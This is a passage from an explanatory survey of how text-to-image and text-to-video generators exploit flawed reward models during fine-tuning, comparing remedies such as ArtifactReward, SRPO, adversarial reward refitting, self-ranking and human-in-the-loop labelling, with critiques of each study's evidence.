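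With the same rewards and settings on FLUX.1-dev, SLAS scored 0.67 on GenEval, compared with 0.54 for DanceGRPO. On the much smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4, SLAS led by only 0.53 to 0.51. GenEval was not a training reward, so the FLUX result suggests that SLAS avoids some loss of accuracy. However, SLAS relies on large advantages being more reliable than small ones. If the reward model scores an image far too high, that image also has a large advantage, which SLAS increases further.

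### Adding more reward models

Combining reward models works best when they make different mistakes. Suppose each model's error has a part shared by all the models, with standard deviation 0.6, and a separate part with standard deviation 0.8. One model's total error then has a standard deviation of √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1. Averaging four models reduces it to √(0.36 + 0.64/4) = 0.72. Adding more models cannot bring it below 0.6, because averaging does not reduce the shared part.

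Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro on HPSv2 and the object detector Grounding DINO together and found a weakness that the two rewards share. The metrics improved more steadily than with either reward alone, but the images still had oversaturated colours and structural artifacts.

In the artifact test described earlier, Grounding DINO usually gave both images the same score, so their ranking under the combined reward usually depends on HPSv2 alone. Because HPSv2 did little better than chance, the combined reward does little to discourage artifacts.

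Hong and colleagues therefore built ArtifactReward, a reward for this fault. They ask Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that answers questions about images, whether the picture contains unrealistic artifacts. The score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

They adjusted the question instead of the model's weights, using about 200 labelled images. In each round, a language model suggested new wordings based on cases where the current question led to a wrong answer, and the best wordings went on to the next round. One resulting question mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to disregard deliberate artistic styles.

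ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 test pairs, with two ties, for an accuracy of 80%. The best existing reward model, ImageReward, had an accuracy of 68%. The 80% figure may be too high if the test pairs overlap with the images used to adjust the question.

The next table shows how the larger version of Janus-Pro scored on the WISE benchmark, with GPT-4o as the judge, when Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to its training.

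| Training reward | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPSv2 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPSv2 + ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| HPSv2 + Grounding DINO | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| All three | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

Adding Grounding DINO to HPSv2 brought realism back above the base model's level. ArtifactReward raised it considerably further but lowered the aesthetic score in both cases. Hong and colleagues attribute the lower score to less exaggerated colour, which would make part of the drop a correction rather than a loss of quality.

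The gains were smaller on a second benchmark, which uses two fine-tuned language models as judges. One of them gives a single rating for clarity, authenticity and aesthetics. For the smaller Janus-Pro, ArtifactReward raised this rating from 0.424 to 0.446 when combined with HPSv2, but only from 0.448 to 0.449 when added to HPSv2 and Grounding DINO. Neither benchmark uses human raters. ArtifactReward also requires running a 7-billion-parameter model on every training image, and the generator may learn to exploit that model's errors too.

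### Targets that differ by prompt

The highest score a good image can get depends on the prompt. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* that ignoring this difference causes reward hacking. Many methods minimise a loss such as C − Σ w_k · r_k, where r_k is the score from reward model k, w_k is its weight, and C is one target for all prompts. If C is higher than any good image for a prompt can score, the generator can reach it only by exploiting the reward models.

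Setting C lower for some prompts would change nothing, because C is a constant and has no effect on the gradient. The problem is that this loss never stops pushing every score upward. A target helps if the push weakens as the image approaches it, as it does in Ba and colleagues' method.

The method has four steps:

1. Before training, the base model makes 50 images for each prompt, and several reward models score them. The method keeps the images on the Pareto frontier, meaning those that no other image matches or beats on every score. With two rewards, images scoring (0.8, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.6) would both be on the frontier, but one scoring (0.5, 0.5) would not.
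2. During training, optimal transport matches the scores of new images to the frontier. It finds the pairing with the lowest total squared distance, and training reduces that distance by backpropagating through the reward models and the last two denoising steps.
3. Every 100 steps, GPT-4o checks the generated images for early signs of reward hacking. If it finds any, training drops the reward model responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint.
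4. Once the remaining reward models appear stable, the stored frontier gives way to a moving one. Each new image now has as its targets the other current images for the same prompt that beat it.

The first stage limits reward hacking because its targets are scores that ordinary images from the base model have already reached. This also limits real improvement, so the targets rise in the last stage.

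In the main experiment, Ba and colleagues started with CLIP, HPSv2, and two preference models of their own, ICT and HP. The GPT-4o check removed HPSv2 at step 200 and CLIP at step 600, and the moving frontier took over at step 800. The combined reward therefore changed during training, even though each reward model's weights stayed fixed.

Ba and colleagues measured how often an image beat the one from their base model, Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo, on several rewards at once. On both ICT and HP, 48.0% of their method's images did, compared with 36.2% for training on HP alone, the best alternative. On all four rewards, the figures were 17.1% and 13.7%. The method was trained on these rewards, so the results mainly show that it balances them well. Held-out metrics rose only slightly, with PickScore going from 22.74 to 22.82.

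The human evaluation is more persuasive. Ten annotators compared images for prompts from DiffusionDB and preferred the new method to the base model 76% of the time, to a weighted mixture of the four rewards 80%, and to training on HP alone 61%. Ba and colleagues describe a study with 300 prompts, but all seven published win rates match whole numbers of votes out of 93. If each comparison had only 93 votes, the lead over HP alone would be 57 to 36, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

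Much of the benefit comes from removing the weak reward models. With the stored frontier alone, 7.4% of images improved on all four scores. Adding the GPT-4o check raised this to 14.9%, and the moving frontier brought it to 17.1%. Computing the frontiers in advance took two hours, about 12% of the total training time, and each training step took 3% longer.

### Scoring one image under two descriptions

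Shen and colleagues use a single reward model but subtract one of its scores from another. Their method, SRPO, adds a desired quality to the prompt, such as "realistic photo", and scores the image. It then scores the same image with an undesired quality, such as "CG render", and takes the difference:

r_SRPO(x) = r(x, desired wording) − r(x, undesired wording)

Suppose an image scores 0.30 with the first wording and 0.28 with the second, a difference of 0.02. Making its colours redder raises the scores to 0.32 and 0.30 because the reward model overrates reddish tones. The difference is still 0.02, so the generator gets no extra reward for the change.

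For a reward built like CLIP, the score is proportional to the dot product of an image vector f(x) and a text vector. The difference between an image's scores under the two wordings is therefore proportional to f(x) · (C₁ − C₂), where C₁ and C₂ are the text vectors for those wordings. A bias cancels completely only if it affects both scores equally. If red tones raise the score more for "realistic photo" than for "CG render", some of the bias remains.

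Subtracting the score under one wording from the score under the other can also cancel out real merits. An image with the right number of wolves may score higher under both wordings, so the difference does little to reward correct counting.

SRPO can also train on early denoising steps. It adds known noise to a finished image, lets the generator remove a small part of it, and removes the rest exactly. The reward model then scores a fairly clear image even at high noise levels. Shen and colleagues call this part Direct-Align and also tested it alone, with the ordinary HPSv2.1 reward.

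| Model | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward | Realism rated excellent | Aesthetics rated excellent | Overall rated excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.289 | 22.67 | 1.115 | 8.2% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| Direct-Align, ordinary reward | 0.294 | 23.03 | 1.223 | 5.9% | 8.7% | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 23.04 | 1.118 | 38.9% | 40.5% | 29.4% |

Human ratings improved far more than any of the automatic metrics. SRPO and Direct-Align have nearly the same PickScore, and Direct-Align has the higher ImageReward score, but annotators gave SRPO the top overall rating more than seven times as often as Direct-Align. The gain comes from the relative reward, since Direct-Align with the ordinary reward did slightly worse than the base model.

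The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from cancelling bias. SRPO also prompted the reward model to score realism, which the annotators rated, while the other runs had no such prompt. In a separate test on 200 photo prompts, adding realism words to the base model's prompts didn't close the gap, so prompting for realism at generation time isn't enough on its own. A run that rewards the "realistic photo" score without subtracting the other score would help separate the effect of the realism prompt from that of cancelling bias.

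SRPO takes 5.3 GPU-hours, compared with 480 for DanceGRPO. Its main limitation is that the reward model must have learned the added words. Control was strongest for "painting", the most frequent style word in the reward model's training data. For the rarer "Cyberpunk", the images developed grid-like artifacts and people rated most of them about the same as the base model's.

The method also can't be applied directly to a reward that ignores the prompt, such as an aesthetic predictor. For that predictor, Shen and colleagues instead subtract the score of a slightly noisy copy of the image, and report that this reduces reward hacking too.

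### Faults that every reward shares

Except for the KL penalty and SLAS, these remedies work only on faults that lower some score or that a person notices. GARDO flags an image only if the LAION predictor and ImageReward rank it lower than the training reward does. Neither model reliably scored the clean image higher in the artifact test, so GARDO would often miss a fault such as a bent tennis racket.

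If every reward model overrates images with a particular fault, an image with that fault can outscore all the others and become a target in Ba and colleagues' method. SRPO removes a bias only if the bias affects the scores under both prompt wordings similarly, and the designer has to choose those wordings.

The KL penalty doesn't depend on anyone recognising the fault, but it gives little protection against faults that are already common in the base model's images. Suppose 20% of the base model's images have malformed hands, and the reward model scores these images 0.5 higher than otherwise equally good ones with normal hands. With β = 0.5, 40% of the optimal generator's images have malformed hands. A larger β would reduce this increase, but it would also reduce every real improvement.

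Adding a reward for the missing quality is more precise, but someone has to know what is missing. Ba and colleagues gave GPT-4o examples, collected in advance, of how each of their reward models fails. Hong and colleagues could build ArtifactReward because people had noticed the damage in the generated pictures and labelled examples of it.

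## Does it help to update the reward model during training?

Updating the reward model can correct errors that appear only after the generator has changed, but each update needs information about what a good image is. Researchers have tried using reference images, the generator's own judgements and new labels from people, and each can fail in a different way.

### Learning from reference images

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, noticed that existing reward models give low scores to many high-quality images. Their method, Adv-GRPO, uses such images as references to correct the reward model while the generator trains. The generator is Stable Diffusion 3, and Qwen-Image produces eight reference images for each prompt.

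One version starts with PickScore as the reward and trains the generator with GRPO. During training, it compares the average score of the generated images with that of the reference images. If the generated images score higher, Mao and colleagues treat this as a sign of possible reward hacking and update the last two layers of PickScore's image network. The update minimises

L_reward = −E_ref[ log R(x) ] − E_gen[ log(1 − R(x)) ]

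Here R(x) is the reward model's estimate of the probability that x is a reference image, and E_ref and E_gen are averages over the reference and generated images. This is the loss of a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images and another learns to detect them.

If the reward model learned this task perfectly, its log-odds for an image x would be log(p_ref(x) / p(x)), where p_ref is the distribution of the reference images and p is the generator's distribution. Suppose 90% of the generated images have garish colours but only 10% of the reference images do. Garish colours then lower an image's score by log 9, or about 2.2, and natural colours raise it by the same amount. Once only 10% of the generated images are garish, both effects are zero. Unlike with ArtifactReward, nobody has to notice the fault before it can be corrected.

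Twelve experts compared the results on 100 prompts for each pair of methods. Adv-GRPO and Flow-GRPO had reached almost the same PickScore (22.78 and 22.82, up from 21.70 for the base model). The experts preferred Adv-GRPO's image quality 70.0% of the time. Because the scores were close, this preference is better evidence than a comparison after equal training time.

Mao and colleagues also report an 85.3% win rate over Flow-GRPO on aesthetics when the reward is OCR accuracy, but they didn't update a reward model in that run. OCR accuracy comes from a fixed rule, so they mixed it with a CLIP score for similarity to the reference images. The result is evidence for using reference images, not for updating the reward model.

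The updates made PickScore less harmful, but some bias remained with both PickScore and OCR. The experts preferred the PickScore-trained model's aesthetics to the base model's 72.6% of the time, but its image quality was worse. Training on OCR slightly reduced aesthetics.

A possible reason appears in the training curves. The generated images scored higher than the reference images throughout training, which is the warning sign that triggers an update. If the curves show the updated reward model's scores, its corrections never caught up with the generator. But the curves may show the original PickScore, in which case we can learn little from them about the updates.

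### What the reference images determine

To avoid PickScore's biases, Mao and colleagues also built a reward on DINOv2, the predecessor of the DINOv3 network in GARDO. They froze DINOv2 and trained a small classifier on its features to separate reference images from generated ones. The classifier classifies both the whole image and randomly selected small patches, and they update it ten times for each generator update.

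This version did better, and experts preferred it to the base model on aesthetics (72.4% of the time), prompt match and quality. It also won 93.5% of the quality comparisons against Flow-GRPO trained on PickScore. OCR accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.69 and GenEval from 0.61 to 0.69, although neither was used as the reward.

But the method's idea of quality comes entirely from the reference images. With the ideal log-odds as the reward, the average score of the generator's images is

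E_gen[ log(p_ref(x) / p(x)) ] = −KL(p ‖ p_ref)

The highest possible value is zero, which the generator reaches when its images have the same distribution as the reference set. If Qwen-Image often makes a mistake, training therefore rewards the generator for copying it. A developer who already has the best available generator would need photographs or commissioned artwork instead, because no other generator's images would be good enough.

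In a further experiment, the same method used anime pictures as references and moved Stable Diffusion 3 toward an anime style. The reward therefore measures resemblance to the references. This is useful for customising a generator, but it improves quality only if the references are better than the generator's own images.

With only 200 reference images, DINO similarity rose from 0.592 to 0.621, the same value as with the full set. This metric measures resemblance to references, so it can't show whether 200 images cover enough subjects and styles for general use.

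Ordinary supervised training on good images also teaches a model to produce similar ones, but the adversarial method seems to have some advantage. Experts preferred the DINO version to a supervised model more than 70% of the time on both aesthetics and quality. On OCR accuracy, however, the two were almost level, at 0.69 for the DINO version and 0.68 for the supervised model.

### Refitting can still end in collapse

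Another weakness of adversarial training is that the reward model can rely on details people don't notice, because it only has to recognise generated images. The generator then learns to remove those details instead of making better pictures.

The clearest evidence of this danger comes from video. In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, a text-to-video generator, and ran no experiments on still images. Their reward model reads the generator's internal features and scores noisy, compressed videos, which saves the computation needed to decode them.

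With a fixed reward model and no other constraint, the reward approached its maximum within about 20 updates. The videos began to blur by step 15 and had collapsed by step 100. Adding the ordinary training loss on real videos slowed the damage, as the table shows. Motion is the percentage of test videos with substantial movement, as measured by VBench.

| Step | Reward | Motion | Image quality | Subject consistency |
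|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 | 97.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 97.59 |

The generator's reward rose while it made more videos with almost no motion. Subject consistency improved because a subject that stays still looks the same in every frame. In a separate measurement, the reward model's average score for generated videos rose from 0.666 to 0.781 during training while its score for real ones stayed near 0.55, so it had overrated generated videos even before training began.

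CORE updates the small network that turns features into a score, called the reward head. The head gets ten updates on the generator's latest samples before each update of the generator. Its loss uses a preferred real video x⁺, a less preferred real video x⁻ and a generated video x_gen, all for the same prompt:

L_R = −log σ( r(x⁺) − r(x_gen) ) − 0.5 · log σ( r(x⁺) − r(x⁻) )

The first term trains the head to score the preferred real video above the generated one. The second requires it to rank real videos by quality, so it can't minimise the loss just by detecting generated videos.

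The generator's loss has three parts. The first raises the generated video's score only until it matches the score of the preferred real video. The second, the kernel anchor, keeps the features of the generated video close to those of the real one. The third is the ordinary training loss on real videos.

Fresh samples alone did not keep the reward model reliable. Su and colleagues refitted the reward head without the matching target or the kernel anchor, using a fixed target score instead. Motion rose to 89.67 by step 300 but fell to 19.44 by step 750, lower than any motion value in the table for the fixed reward model. With a higher learning rate, it fell to 16.67 by step 450.

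The full CORE method scored 84.92 in total on VBench, compared with 83.96 for the base model. SIPO, the offline method with importance weights, scored 84.78 with the same base model, so the advantage over offline training is small. CORE had a larger lead on how well videos matched their prompts (82.20 to 81.02), but SIPO scored higher on quality.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from refitting the reward model. The kernel anchor raised motion by 12 to 15 points. Su and colleagues explain that it makes the generator copy the camera and object movement of the matched real video. The updated head gave real and generated videos nearly the same score, about 0.55, so it had little influence on many updates. A run with a fixed reward model and the same matching target and kernel anchor would show what refitting adds.

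The published figures are also inconsistent. In the main results, CORE averages 84.05 over six VBench measures at step 600, compared with 81.38 for the base model. The appendix, which is meant to cover every run, lists two runs of the full method at step 600, which average 81.0 and 81.4. By those figures, the method produced more motion but no overall improvement. Image quality was lower than the base model's in both sets of results, and no human raters judged the videos.

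Image generators can hack a reward model for the same basic reason, since they can also produce outputs unlike the examples it learned from. The collapse may happen at a different speed, because CORE's reward model shares the generator's features and its gradient passes through only one denoising step, whereas PickScore scores a finished image. An image generator also can't exploit the reward by removing motion, as a video generator can, although producing near-identical compositions is a similar shortcut.

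CORE's second loss term would be easy to try on images. Adv-GRPO treats all reference images as equally good, so its reward model learns only to separate them from generated ones. Adding human preference pairs, such as those in Pick-a-Pic, would also train it to rank images by quality.

### Letting the generator rank its own images

Reference images are unnecessary if the generator can be used to score its own images. *SAIL* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) does this with the implicit reward from Diffusion-DPO, which compares how well the trained generator and a reference model denoise each image.

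SAIL starts with 50,000 human preference pairs, about 6% of the 851,293 available in the second version of Pick-a-Pic, and trains the generator on them with Diffusion-DPO. Each later round has four steps:

1. The generator makes eight images for each of 10,000 or 20,000 new prompts.
2. It scores every image with its implicit reward, averaged over ten random draws of noise and noise level.
3. The best and worst images for each prompt become a preference pair.
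4. The generator trains on these pairs, mixed with some of the original human pairs.

The table compares SAIL with Diffusion-DPO trained on the full dataset, with Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the base model.

| Model | Human pairs | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv2 | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 20.62 | −0.013 | 26.21 | 5.38 |
| SAIL before self-ranking | 50,000 | 20.80 | 0.072 | 26.38 | 5.42 |
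| SAIL after three rounds | 50,000 | 21.00 | 0.233 | 26.75 | 5.49 |
| Diffusion-DPO | about 850,000 | 21.07 | 0.206 | 26.57 | 5.48 |

SAIL beat full-data Diffusion-DPO on three of the four metrics, all but PickScore, which was trained on the same kind of human choices as Diffusion-DPO. The pattern was the same on SDXL. PickScore may therefore reflect information in the other 800,000 pairs that self-ranking can't recover. All of these metrics are automatic, so the results don't show which model people would prefer.

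Self-ranking applies what the generator learned from the first 50,000 pairs to new prompts and images, without adding new information about human taste. This can still help, just as a reward model fitted to stored comparisons helped language models in the work described earlier.

The generator may reinforce its own errors. Suppose training on the human preference pairs doubles one image's probability relative to another's, compared with the reference model. In an idealised version of SAIL that fits the implicit reward exactly and keeps β the same in every round, each further round doubles the log-ratio and so squares this factor, to 4 and then 16. The preference grows whether it was correct or came from a mistaken label.

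He, Fu and colleagues saw signs of this when they left the human pairs out of later rounds. Images from different random seeds became similar, the implicit rewards rose too high, and the generator became less accurate at ranking images. They call this a significant drop in performance, but their figures show a milder problem. In the second round without human pairs, PickScore fell from 20.89 to 20.86, while ImageReward and HPSv2 still improved. All three scores were higher with the human pairs included.

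Repeating the old labels limits the drift but can't correct errors in those labels. A larger set of human-labeled pairs helped more. When the starting model was Diffusion-DPO trained on the full dataset, two rounds of self-ranking raised its ImageReward score from 0.206 to 0.430 and its PickScore from 21.07 to 21.27.

Self-ranking also did better than ranking by a weak external reward model. When the LAION aesthetic predictor ranked the images for one round, the aesthetic score rose to 5.53, compared with 5.46 under self-ranking, but the HPSv2 score fell slightly. He, Fu and colleagues did not repeat this test with a stronger reward model such as PickScore.

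### Replacing the score with a game

Every reward discussed so far gives each image a single number, which assumes that preferences are consistent. Hu and colleagues point out that real preferences can be circular. For some prompt, people might prefer photos to paintings, paintings to drawings, and drawings to photos, and no set of scores can represent all three preferences.

Diffusion Nash preference optimisation needs only the probability that one image beats another. It treats training as a game in which two generators compete to make the images people prefer, with a KL penalty on both. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a generator that no other can beat once the penalty is included.

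For example, suppose each of the circular preferences holds two thirds of the time, and the generator makes 80% photos, 10% paintings and 10% drawings. Against these images, a drawing wins 62% of the time, a photo 50% and a painting 38%, so training moves the generator toward drawings. As drawings become common, paintings start to win more often, so no style keeps its advantage.

Write W(x) for the probability that image x beats an image from the current generator, p_now. The target for the next round is

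p_next(x | c) ∝ exp( W(x) / η ) · p_base(x | c)^γ · p_now(x | c)^(1−γ)

The parameter η limits the size of each step, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the target depends on the base model rather than the current generator. In practice, training uses a form of the Diffusion-DPO loss that compares the new generator with a blend of those two models. Setting γ = 1 gives online DPO.

With γ = 1/2, the method beat online DPO on average. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, its SDXL images scored higher than the original model's in 77.7% of comparisons, averaged over five metrics, compared with 74.2% for online DPO. But on PartiPrompts, a varied set of test prompts, its images beat the original SDXL's on CLIP score only 45.8% of the time, so they may have matched their prompts slightly less well.

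These experiments don't test the main idea, because the judge was fixed. The same five frozen scoring models chose the training pairs and supplied the test metrics, as in the online DPO runs. The training didn't include any person's circular preferences, and an image that all five models overrate would win the game every time.

A weaker KL penalty may also explain part of the gain. If the judge acts like a fixed reward r, the target distribution in each round is proportional to p_base^γ · p_now^(1−γ) · exp(r/β). Repeating this until the model stops changing gives a distribution proportional to p_base · exp(r / (γβ)). Hu and colleagues set β to 5,000 for both methods, so γ = 1/2 leads to the same optimum as online DPO with β = 2,500. Training online DPO at that value would show how much of the gain comes from the game itself.

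### Asking people during training

New human labels avoid these problems more directly, because people can judge the generator's current images. But this approach needs many labels. D3PO, which learns from human choices collected during training, needed about 5,000 of them to teach Stable Diffusion to draw more normal hands.

*HERO* (Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used 1,152 labelled images to raise the share of normal hands from 11.9% to 34.2%, similar to the 33.3% for D3PO. In each of nine rounds, a person marked 128 images made from the prompt "1 hand" as good or bad and chose the best one.

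HERO learns a new reward from each batch of labels. A small network maps images to vectors so that good images lie closer to the best one than bad images do. For one good and one bad image, the loss is

max( 0, s(best, bad) − s(best, good) + 0.5 )

where s is the cosine similarity between two vectors. The published formula has the two similarities the other way round, which would push good images away from the best one, so this is probably a misprint. Each image's reward is its similarity to the best image, and DDPO uses these rewards to update the generator.

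Half of the images in the next batch start from slightly altered copies of the noise that produced the best image, and the rest start from altered copies of the noise that produced the good ones.

Hiranaka and colleagues used 512 labels for each of four other tasks. Three people each trained a model for every task and judged the results. The table shows the average success rates, including those of the base model with a prompt that GPT-4 had rewritten.

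| Task | Base model | Rewritten prompt | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One blue rose in a vase | 35.4% | 47.9% | 80.7% |
| Black cat inside a cardboard box | 42.2% | 36.5% | 75.0% |
| Narcissus and its reflection | 40.6% | 27.6% | 91.2% |
| Mountains from a train window | 41.2% | 93.8% | 99.5% |

The improvement is large on three tasks. For the mountains, rewriting the prompt achieved almost as much without any labels. HERO's images started from noise that had already produced images people favoured, while the base model's started from ordinary noise, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changes to the generator's weights. Choosing starting noise in this way may also reduce variety.

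The learned similarity helps, but simple labels provide most of the benefit. On the narcissus task, labeling good images 1 and bad ones 0 gave a success rate of 78%, compared with 91% for the full method.

The people who trained the models also judged the results, so the success rates measure how well each model suits its own trainer. This is reasonable for personal use, but a trainer's preferences would bias a public generator. In the mountain task, one person preferred green scenery and another preferred snow, and each model kept its trainer's preference when given a related prompt about a hiker.

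The amount of labeling required is the main obstacle to wider use. HERO trains on one prompt at a time, so covering 1,000 prompts would take 512,000 labels, almost as many as in PickScore's entire training set. Training to reduce nudity on a single prompt did, however, raise the share of safe images on 14 other risky prompts from 57.5% to 87.0%. Improvements in counting or layout may not transfer as easily.

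Collecting labels during training can lower the cost of finding a flaw in the reward model, because training makes images that exploit the flaw more common. In the earlier example of the rare glitch, a labeller would have to check about 10,000 of the base model's images to find one with the glitch. After training against the flawed reward, a batch of 64 would contain about 46, so even a small batch of labels would expose the hacking. A developer could therefore use the reward model for most updates, have people label images at regular intervals, and refit the reward model whenever they start to disagree with it.
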